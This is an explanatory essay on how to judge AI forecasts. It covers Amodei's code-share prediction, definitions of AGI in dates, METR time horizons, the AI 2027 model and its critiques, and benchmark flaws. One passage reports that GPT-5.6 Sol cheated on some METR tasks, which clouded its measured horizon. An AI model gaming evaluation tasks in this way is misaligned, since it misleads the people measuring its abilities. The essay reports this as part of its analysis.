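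Amodei's prediction was still better than that makes it sound. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025 and over 80% fifteen months later. He was wrong about the date but right that the share would climb very steeply, at least at his own company. That rise also counts against the view of anyone who dismissed the whole idea in March 2025.

Google and Anthropic both sell the tools whose use they are reporting, and no outsider has checked either company's figure. "Written by AI" also means different things in different rows. The Utrecht figure covers functions written with AI's support, which is a looser standard than code nobody had to rewrite. DX's first-quarter report gave 27.4%, but its next report put the same quarter at 34%.

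Counting AI's contributions directly is no easier. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of AI coding tools. It combined several methods and found 850,157 contributions made with Anthropic's Claude Code. Searching for bot accounts, the method most adoption studies rely on, would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%.

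Amodei had not written a rule for resolving his prediction, so Redwood Research wrote one. The rule counts code from the kind of work that Anthropic's employees do or might have done, probably measured by what they commit to the relevant repositories. It excludes code that AI systems produce during their own training, and probably one-off code that nobody merges. Redwood Research calls it charitable to apply the prediction only to Anthropic, because the prediction looks less accurate for the whole profession. That is debatable, because firms that write routine software might rely on AI more than a firm building something new.

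In the same post, Redwood Research predicted that reaching 90% would take between 9 and 15 months from the original statement, a window that ended in June 2026. It is hard to tell whether that prediction was right. Anthropic's "over 80%" is a cautious figure, because the company's tracing has gaps and some of the untraced lines came from other automatic tools. The true share might have been above 90% by then or some way below it. Even a clear resolution rule can leave a close case undecided when nobody publishes the measurement it requires.

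### A weak claim heard as a strong one

An argument equivocates when a word changes meaning partway through. "AI writes 90% of the code, so we need 90% fewer programmers" equivocates on what programmers do, treating writing code as the whole job. Amodei complained to Patel that people had heard him predict the second thing when he had said only the first. He then set out a series of claims, each stronger than the last:

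1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes all of them.
3. AI does 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing and writing memos.
4. AI does all the tasks that engineers do today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

Patel pointed out that the first two need not imply much. Compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions, have long written all the code that computers run. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), an early study of GitHub data from 2018 to 2024, supports him. It found that a developer who moved to using AI for 30% of her code made 2.4% more contributions per quarter. The tools have improved a great deal since, so that number is out of date, but the share of code written by AI is still a different measure from the amount of work done. How a high share affects the speed of AI research is another separate question.

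People who took the strong reading misread Amodei, who had said in his original answer that programmers would keep some of the work. But correcting that misreading doesn't make the weaker claim about AI's share of the code true. In September 2025, as Redwood Research quotes him, he said people thought the prediction was false "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". In the same remark he put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at "70, 80, 90%". If the share was 70%, the prediction is false on the weak reading too.

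People also misread the other half of the prediction, in which Amodei said that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all the code. Redwood Research notes that people often repeat this as a flat forecast. That is unfair to him, but because he said "may", no result in March 2026 could have refuted his claim.

### Three dates for AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute a month earlier, gave 2050 as its expert panel's median date for AGI. A headline writer could call all three the date of AGI. Their definitions are below.

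| | Metaculus, weakly general | Metaculus, general | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2028 | October 2032 | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Conversation | Pass for human in a typed chat | Pass for human for two hours against hostile questioners, with images and sound | No separate test |
| Knowledge | School-leaver maths at the 75th percentile; 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to | 90% on average in a test of 57 subjects, and at least 75% in each | Better than the 90th-percentile professional |
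| Programming | None | 90% of interview-level problems right first time | Same standard as any other profession |
| Dealing with objects | Explore a 1980s video game | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions | Left out |
| Breadth | The tests listed | The tests listed | Every mainly non-physical occupation |

Both questions were on Metaculus and drew similar numbers of forecasters, so the four-year gap between their forecasts probably comes mostly from their definitions. The harder question also requires a robot and tougher exams.

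The next 18 years are harder to explain. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition drops the model car requirement, which should make the predicted date earlier. But it also replaces the exams with a requirement that AI beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which should make the date later, perhaps much later. For example, a system can answer law questions well and still be worse than most lawyers at running a case.

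The 2050 date also assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100, to which panel members gave a median chance of 80%. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is 0.8 × 0.5, or about 40%. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different questions. But without the assumption, the date by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not is later than 2050, which widens the gap with Metaculus.

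*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), suggests that differences in definition could account for all of the disagreement between predictions. It discusses a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but adoption seems unlikely to take 69 years if the machines are better at everything. Rewording a question while keeping its definition moved answers by 10 to 15 years.

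Definitions can slip even inside a careful document. Sarma and colleagues first describe "high-level machine intelligence" as outperforming people at every task. In their chapter on definitions it means doing most professions at least as well as a typical person, which is far easier. (They say that language models drafted most of the text, with researchers directing and checking it.)

Some of the disagreement must be real, though, and one way to find it is to compare forecasts where the earlier date is for a target that is at least as hard. In early 2026 Amodei gave a 90% chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He had explained in 2025 that he meant systems as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any work that a person can do remotely. That is about as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, and probably more so.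 Yet the panel's answers imply about a 40% chance of meeting the institute's definition by 2050, so changing the definitions would not reconcile the two forecasts. Sarma and colleagues likewise report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

The gap between the Metaculus dates comes mostly from different definitions. The gap between 2032 and 2050 mixes differences in definition with differences between forecasters, and nobody has separated the two. Someone could do so fairly easily by asking the same forecasters all three questions.

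### Where the "if" goes

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. People can easily drop a condition like "before 2100" when they repeat a prediction, because the sentence still makes sense without it.

A prediction can lose its condition even when it is quoted accurately, as an example from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks they can finish by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. *When AI builds itself* reports that this length has been doubling about every four months. "If this trend holds", it continues, tasks that take a person days could come into range in 2026. It says in the next sentence that in 2027 AI systems "could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks". The "if" plainly applies to both sentences, but quoting only the second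 leaves it out.

A second condition is in a footnote. The main text describes the tasks as ones AI systems can "reliably complete", but according to the footnote, METR's main measure is the length of task at which they succeed half the time. Most people would not call that reliable. After a few retellings, "if the trend holds, AI could succeed half the time at software tasks that take weeks" may well become "AI will do weeks of work by 2027".

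The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes median dates that assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. These dates are therefore poor predictions of what will happen if a government or company decides to slow down, and someone who expects a slowdown can accept the group's whole analysis and still give a later date. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that current investment and improvement will continue, but they say so in their introduction, so readers who stop at the summary won't see it.

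Once readers have identified a condition that a forecast left out, they also need to ask how likely that condition is. The forecaster may have a good answer, so identifying the condition doesn't by itself refute the forecast.

### Concepts that won't hold still

A forecaster could reasonably object that requiring exact definitions favours trivial predictions. Nobody has an exact definition of intelligence or of a transformed economy, and insisting on one pushes people towards whatever is easy to count. Metaculus's criteria for weakly general AI are exact, but they make the date depend partly on performance in a video game from 1984. Redwood Research worked hard to pin down the share of code written by AI, yet considers it a poor measure of automation because no one knows how to convert it into how much faster engineers work.

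A forecaster can define two quantities exactly and still have almost no data on how they are related. Costa examined public records for 62 AI systems and found only seven with both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR measurement.

A forecaster can partly solve this problem by naming several indicators, none of which captures the concept alone, and saying in advance how many must be met. The columnist might pick accounting jobs, hours billed per client and the share of tax returns that no person reviews. If she chooses among them afterwards, the problem remains. Another partial solution is to give a range of dates for each of several definitions, as Amodei could have done with his five claims about software engineering.

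Another remedy is to name a judge. The answer to the Forecasting Research Institute's question depends on whether most of its panel will agree that AGI exists. That lets people forecast something they can't define, much as people can bet on a figure-skating competition. But the panel's standards may drift over the decades, and members who predicted a late date may be slow to admit that AGI arrived early. An outside judge would reduce the second problem but not the first.

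Even remedies for vague predictions tend to be somewhat vague themselves. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set concrete triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. To use that trigger, an official would first have to decide what counts as AI research and whether to measure it in hours, experiments, spending or lines of code.

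## When does a rising trend justify a date?

A forecaster who has said exactly what she is predicting still needs a reason for the date. Many forecasters get the date by extrapolation. They plot some measure of AI progress against time, fit a curve to the points and extend it into the future until it crosses a level they consider important. This can work well, as it has with Moore's law, but the data stop at the present, so the date also depends on assumptions about what happens next.

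Suppose AI systems scored 10%, 20% and 40% on an accounting exam in three successive years. The columnist predicts that they will score 80% next year and replace accountants soon afterwards. Her argument needs five premises:

1. The measure stays comparable. Nobody has made the exam easier or leaked the questions.
2. The curve has the right shape. Steady doubling can't be right for long here, because it would give a score of 160% the year after next.
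3. The fitted period is representative. Three good years may have followed ten flat ones.
4. The causes of the rise persist. If scores rose because companies kept spending more on computing power, they have to go on doing so.
5. The threshold means what she says it means. A system that scores 80% would have to be able to do an accountant's job.

### Effort and insight

Whether the causes of a trend will persist depends partly on the kind of work behind it. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", where people can expect to reach a goal with enough work and money, from problems that need insight, meaning new and unexpected ideas. Grind is usually quite predictable. For example, managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take, provided they aren't working on it themselves. Moore's law may be the extreme case of predictable grind, because it averages the efforts of many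 engineers in many fields.

Insight is much harder to date. Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, since the nineteenth century, and their past efforts give no obvious way to predict when anyone will prove it. Armstrong and colleagues argue that if building human-level AI is a similar problem, predicted dates deserve far wider margins of error. Most forecasters who get a date for AI from Moore's law assume that once computers are fast enough, building AI will take only effort. Armstrong and colleagues think that advocates of whole brain emulation are among the few who have argued convincingly for this assumption.

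A steady trend can depend on many new ideas as well as on added resources. Language models have improved through more computing power, data and staff, but also through ideas such as having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. A smooth curve suggests that such ideas have arrived often enough to keep it smooth, but a forecaster can't tell from the curve whether the next obstacle will be like the earlier ones.

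### METR's time horizon

Forecasters predicting advanced AI probably extend METR's time horizon more often than any other trend. The time horizon measures how long a task AI systems can finish, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives it at 50% and 80% reliability. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the system should succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the system itself may need only minutes.

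Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR measures how long people take on each task and runs the AI system on it about eight times. It then fits a curve that gives the chance of success based on the logarithm of task length, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. An 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

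*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

The tasks were all software engineering or research, and took people between one second and 16 hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls the narrow subject matter an important limitation and looks for similar trends in areas such as self-driving and general computer use, though often with less robust data. The length of the tasks has become a more pressing problem, because when systems succeed at most of METR's tasks, their horizons depend on a handful of the longest ones.

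In June 2026 it was almost impossible to give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon, because the model had cheated on some tasks and the estimate depended heavily on how METR (2026) scored those attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard practice, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400, which is more than five working years. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

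Going from a horizon of 11.3 hours to one of 270 takes about 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the choice of how to score cheating changes the result by about a year and a half of progress. Anyone who plots a single point for this model has made that choice, whether or not they mention it.

### Choosing where the trend begins

A forecaster also has to choose how much past data to fit. Suppose she wants to know when AI will be able to do a year's worth of software work, about 2,000 working hours, and starts from a horizon of 16 hours. The horizon must grow 125-fold, which is almost exactly seven doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which updated the task set and recalculated the trend, allows at least three estimates of how long that will take.

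| Period fitted | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.5 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.7 years |

All three rows use the same organisation's measurements and assume steady doubling, yet the latest date is two years after the earliest. The period since 2024 reflects how companies build AI now, but it contains fewer systems, so a short burst of progress would affect it more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* raised the possibility that companies had gained a one-time boost by training models to act as agents, in which case growth would slow once the easy gains ran out. The period since 2019 smooths out such bursts, but it includes early models that could do almost none of the tasks. A forecaster who gives only one of these dates should explain why she chose that period, though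 it would be better to give all three.

### The curve in AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and then, depending on what governments do, may kill everyone. The project also released an accompanying mathematical model of when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder". The project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes this as a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

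The simpler of the model's two versions extended METR's trend. It started in 2025 from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of about 4.5 months. The main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each chose a horizon at which a system would count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Lifland chose 10 years, to allow for the differences between METR's tasks and real work.

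The model gave 45% of its weight to "superexponential" growth, meaning growth faster than steady doubling. In the particular curve the authors used, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, the second takes 0.9T, the third 0.81T, and so on. The time for n doublings is therefore

T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = T(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1

As n increases, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T/0.1, or 10T. With T at 4.5 months, the total approaches 45 months. An unlimited number of doublings fits into that time, so the horizon reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever its starting value.

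The table compares this curve with steady doubling every 4.5 months. It leaves out two other parts of the model: the time needed to make the system cheap and the speedup from AI helping with AI research.

| Threshold | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | About 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | About 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

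Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. With steady doubling, that difference moves the predicted date by more than two years, but on the steeper curve it moves the date by only about eight months. So although the two forecasters arrive at similar dates, the choice of threshold matters a good deal unless the steeper curve is right.

The 10% matters more, because the curve would reach infinity after 90 months if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, and after 22.5 months if each took 20% less. The original model used exactly 10% in every superexponential run, although it varied most of its other numbers. AI Futures Project says the authors had not spent much time considering different functions and so used a simple one.

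### titotal's objections

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, including its code. One objection concerned the starting value. A Reddit user had changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. The change matters so little on the steeper curve because the roughly 46 doublings from 15 nanoseconds to a month and a half of work take just under 45 months. At a steady 4.5 months each, they would take 17 years.

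The authors replied that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the time the first doubling takes. They argue that the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so a system with a much shorter horizon would also take much longer to double it. A system that starts at 15 nanoseconds would then need about 16 years for its first doubling, which removes the absurd result. This is a good answer to the objection as stated, but it assumes that doublings get easier as horizons get longer. The authors give two arguments for that assumption.

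One argument for faster-than-exponential growth is based on where the trend must end. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has no longest task, so its horizon is infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than that. Researchers at METR had already made the same point. The argument is sound enough if such a system is eventually built, but we can't tell from it when the faster growth would begin. The authors concede that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before then, though they think this unlikely.

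Their other argument is about skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. Long tasks all draw on these abilities, so an AI that gets better at using them should improve at many long tasks together. Lifland estimated the size of this effect without looking at what his estimates implied for the model. Comparing tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks, he estimated that each doubling would take about 7% less time than the one before. Comparing weeks with years, he estimated 30%. He doesn't claim that this is strong evidence, but it suggests that the original curve bent too early and then not sharply enough.

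titotal also showed that the data could not choose between curves. He fitted a version of the authors' curve to METR's measurements, and then a different faster-than-exponential curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. Both passed close to all the points. By 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He went on to draw six curves, each with a plausible story about which points to ignore, and they put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on their own blog.

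A curve that levels off is just as hard to rule out. Many test scores follow a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and flattens at a ceiling. The model's second version used one with an assumed ceiling of 2 for scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a good reference solution scores 1. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it came out at about 0.5, barely above the scores AI models had already reached. The forecasters reasonably rejected that fit, because people had already shown that a score of 1 was possible. But they had to set their ceiling by judgement, because early points on a logistic curve give very little information about where it will flatten.

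He also found, more embarrassingly for the authors, that the simulation didn't use the RE-Bench curve at all. Lifland and Jurkovic had entered their own dates for when AI would reach the top human score, and these differed considerably from the fitted ones. Lifland said the curve had informed their estimates. Forecasters can reasonably adjust a fitted curve by judgement, but a reader who sees a graph of real data beside a forecast will naturally assume that the forecast came from the data. The authors agreed that they should have explained this better. They also apologised for a graph they had shared widely that did not closely match a typical run of their model.

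### What changed after the critique

titotal had found a mistake in how the code calculated the speed-up from AI helping with research. Fixing it moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. A second critic, Peter Johnson, found other problems, and the authors paid each of them $500. With all the corrections, the median from the time-horizon version with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

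These figures partly support both sides. A correction of more than two years shows that the original date deserved little weight. But the authors had claimed that 2027 was a serious possibility, and a 30% chance fits that claim.

titotal's broader complaint was that nobody should make life decisions on the basis of a model with so little support from theory or data. AI Futures Project answers that people can't avoid relying on some timeline. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting that the degree will still be worth having in twenty years, even if she refuses to think about AI. This is a fair defence of making rough models. It is a weaker defence of how the authors presented this one, because a rough guess with a simulation attached can look like a measurement.

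The authors have since become less confident in using the time horizon to predict dates. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that using it to predict an "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone, "has huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon such a system would have, or even whether that horizon would be finite, and people disagree strongly about the curve. The authors now give most weight to coding "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and some to the companies' revenue.

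A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the excess speed-up, meaning the speed-up multiple minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimates that engineers now work at twice their unaided speed, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The method is an improvement because a 20-fold speed-up is more clearly connected to automated coding than a 10-year horizon is.

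However, the present speed-up is much harder to measure than a time horizon. One estimate, 1.04, comes from a METR study that METR thinks was biased downwards, and Kokotajlo treats it as something like a lower bound. Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at about four in an internal survey. If we start from 1.04 and keep Kokotajlo's other numbers, the wait grows from 21 months to about 44.

Kokotajlo finds it striking that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him roughly the same date, and he takes this as some reason for more confidence. It is only a small reason, because he chose the settings for all three, and all three feed into the same larger model of AI progress. He and his co-authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the settings, but may still have been biased towards their existing views.

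### Did the authors predict 2027?

Kokotajlo and Lifland had never been confident that AI would arrive in 2027, though newspapers reported their later dates as a retreat from that prediction. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the 2027 and 2028 that the two versions of the model produced, because he allowed for the model being wrong.

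The confusion comes from two meanings of "most likely". The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the date by which the event has an even chance of having happened. Say a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 and 2029 15% each, and spreads the other half over later years in small amounts. Her mode is 2027 and her median is the end of 2029, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen in 2027. Several newspapers compared the project's old mode with a new median, which made the revision look larger than it was.

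Lifland and his coauthors could have prevented some of this. They put a year in the title and, as they admit, didn't report their medians very prominently. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they meant the story's main features, including its timing, to be what they thought most likely, but he left open whether that meant the median or the mode. He said they thought the particular goals they gave their fictional AIs had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right, but they had to choose some goals for the story.

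By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved to December 2030 and Lifland's to January 2035, though the update that summer made the project's forecasts slightly earlier again.

### Has fast progress confirmed the curve?

AI has improved quickly since the model came out. METR estimates a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, less than half the seven months in its original paper. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, though it was assessing its own forecast. People who dismissed the scenario in 2025 because they expected progress to stall soon have been wrong so far.

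None of this shows that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, because the model's two curves are still close together. By June 2026, 14 months after publication, steady doubling every 4.5 months would have raised the 80% horizon from 15 minutes to about 2.2 hours, and the steeper curve would have raised it to 2.9 hours. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol that month had an interval whose upper bound was eight times its lower bound. Measurements that uncertain can't distinguish between predictions that differ by a third. After two years the curves would be far apart, at about 10 and 38 hours, but the longest of METR's original tasks took people 16 hours.

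Evidence for the steeper curve would be doubling times that keep getting shorter, over enough systems to rule out a single jump from a slow rate to a faster one. Fast growth alone isn't enough, since steady doubling every 89 days would have reached about seven hours by June 2026, ahead of both. Its proponents don't regard the recent speed-up as strong evidence for the steeper curve, and rely more on their two arguments about how AI skills develop.

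People who agree about the curve may still disagree about the date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that a forecaster who thinks tests are a poor guide to human-level AI can expect it to come late without expecting slow progress on the tests. The paper describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. More data points on METR's graph would do little to settle that disagreement.

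### An audit of the measurements

Costa asks whether the public record can support this sort of extrapolation. He had set out to forecast AI milestones but found he couldn't do it without strong extra assumptions, so he audited the data instead. Besides the 62 AI systems, his records cover 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, test results and corrections, up to 12 August 2026. He checked which measurements existed for the same systems and what happened when a test changed.

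Only seven systems have both a METR horizon and an estimate of the computing power used to train them. Companies that keep their models closed rarely disclose how much they used, and 19 of the 27 closed systems have no estimate. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, have an estimate, but none has a METR horizon. A forecaster who relates computing power to ability therefore has to work from a few closed systems that are probably not typical of the rest.

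Changing the test can also change the trend. When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and the new values generally fell within the old margins of error. Costa compared seven systems that had values on both versions and found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 on the new one. At that ratio, a horizon that doubled every six months on the old version would double every five months on the new one, with no change in the AI systems. With only seven systems, the estimate is rough, and its confidence interval runs from 1.02, which would hardly matter, to 1.39. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems with values on both versions.

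Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record came from METR's time-horizon programme. Because these results come from one set of tasks, they can all share the same error, which makes them much weaker evidence than 52 results from separate laboratories. He doesn't blame METR for this, and says its openness about its limitations made the audit possible. He wants other organisations to run long-term measurements that overlap with METR's. He also wants anyone who publishes a dated forecast to state which version of a test it uses, what tools and computing budget the AI had, and how the forecast will be checked.

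The audit has weaknesses too. It is a preprint by a single author, who chose the 62 systems himself and lists four that he knows are missing, so its percentages may not hold for AI systems in general. His comparison of the two METR versions treats the old scores as exact, which they aren't. He also used only public evidence. AI companies may have much fuller records of their own systems, which would help their forecasters but not outsiders who wanted to check the results.

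## Do strong test results show that AI will transform work?

Even if the columnist's trend holds and an AI system scores 80% on the accounting exam next year, that wouldn't show that accountants will lose their jobs. She would need a separate premise for each of the several steps between an exam score and an effect on the economy.

| Step | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| From a score to a skill | The score reflects the skill, and not leaked answers or faulty marking |
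| From that skill to general ability | The system also copes with problems unlike those in the test |
| From general ability to a whole job | The system can do every part of the job, reliably enough for people to stop checking |
| From doing the job to adoption | Firms may legally use the system, can insure it and find it cheaper |
| From adoption to fewer jobs or more output | Demand doesn't grow enough to keep the staff busy (for fewer jobs); no other stage of the work holds output back (for more output) |

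Public predictions often jump from the first row to the last. But AI can reduce employment without doing a whole job. If software saves ten accountants 30% of their time, their firm may decide it needs only seven.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. An AI system receives a project's code and a description of something to fix, then writes a change. The change succeeds if the code then passes tests the system can't see. In the roughly six months to February 2026, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%.

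OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a test it had created. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the hidden tests require a function name that the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

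That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. If passing them requires inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. But OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, so they must have seen this material in training.

Faulty tests lower AI's programming scores, while leaked answers raise them. OpenAI gives no corrected score, so the audit doesn't show whether the old scores overstated or understated AI's programming ability. Critics can also misuse the audit by claiming that most of the benchmark is broken, when the 59.4% applies only to problems that models often failed.

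### Mitchell's four fallacies

Even a flawless test covers only some kinds of problems. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) argues that four mistaken assumptions lead to overconfident predictions about AI.

The first is that narrow intelligence, such as skill at chess, lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so any success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell's examples include praise for IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

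The second assumption is that the same tasks are easy or hard for people and machines. The reverse is often true, as the roboticist Hans Moravec observed. Computers mastered chess long before they could match a toddler at moving around a room. This matters for exams because examiners don't test what they can take for granted in a person. For example, an accounting exam doesn't check whether the candidate notices that a client has misunderstood a question.

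The third fallacy Mitchell describes is being misled by "wishful mnemonics", the computer scientist Drew McDermott's term for naming a program after the human ability its author hopes it has. In 1976 he advised programmers who had called a routine "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. Mitchell argues that the names of tests can mislead in the same way. When machines outscored people on tests named after reading comprehension, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The "SWE" in SWE-bench stands for software engineering, but its problems all come from 12 projects in one programming language.

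The fourth is that intelligence is all in the brain, so a fast enough computer with the right software could be intelligent without a body or emotions. Mitchell cites psychologists and neuroscientists who hold that human thought depends on both.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, answered her in a comment on Eevee🔹's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), a forum post about the paper. He agreed about wishful mnemonics. He also thought Moravec's observation was important, but said it could support optimism about AI too, since maths and physics might be easy for machines, as chess was. He disagreed most about embodied cognition, an idea he found slippery. If it means that thought is closely tied to perception and action, he argued, some AI systems already have both. Eevee🔹 added that findings about embodied cognition could at most show that a mind without a body is hard to build, not impossible.

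On the first fallacy, Ngo thought it was misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, because it could pick up a new task from a few examples, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess.

Later language models have supported Ngo's view. A descendant of GPT-3 powered the first version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as programmers typed. Within a few years, models of the same family could work through a programming task alone, and the same models could also hold conversations and answer exam questions in dozens of subjects. So GPT-3 was a step towards much more general systems, though that doesn't show that this path leads all the way to human-level AI.

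Mitchell's weaker claim, that an impressive result doesn't by itself show progress towards generality, still holds. But "this is a first step" can be true, so it is better treated as an unstated premise than as a fallacy. A reader can check whether the system also does well on tasks that nobody built it for.

Mitchell's own forecast is hard to assess because the paper doesn't give one. Luke Muehlhauser complained in the same comment thread that sceptics like her offered no numbers, so he couldn't tell whether they expected AI later than people who gave them. Another commenter replied that Mitchell had occasionally mentioned timelines of more than a century.

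### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the technology behind deep learning. At a 2016 conference in Toronto he said, "People should stop training radiologists now." According to Data Skeptic, a podcast, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years, then added that "it might be ten years".

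The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about machines from his advice about training. The advice needs several more premises:

1. Within five or ten years, deep learning will read scans better than radiologists.
2. (Unstated) Reading scans is nearly all that radiologists do.
3. (Unstated) Once software reads scans more accurately, hospitals will use it instead of radiologists.
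4. (Unstated) Demand for scans won't grow enough to keep radiologists busy.
5. So hospitals should stop training radiologists now.

The advice doesn't fit well with Hinton's longer estimate. American radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, so if the machines had needed ten years, following the advice would have left hospitals without new radiologists for several years before the machines were ready. The forum page *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* has a slightly paraphrased version of the quotation, in which he addresses this gap by saying that we already have plenty of radiologists.

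The United States now has too few radiologists. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an economist's figure that the number of active radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. *Match Day 2026* (Radiology Business, 2026) reports that training programmes offered 1,478 places in 2026, 5% more than in 2025, although fewer people applied.

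The first premise came true early, but only on narrow tests. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Deena Mousa describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models, she explains in a passage Gans quotes, look for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even part of a day's work. Models can also lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when used in a different hospital, according to *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, Slashdot's summary of her article.

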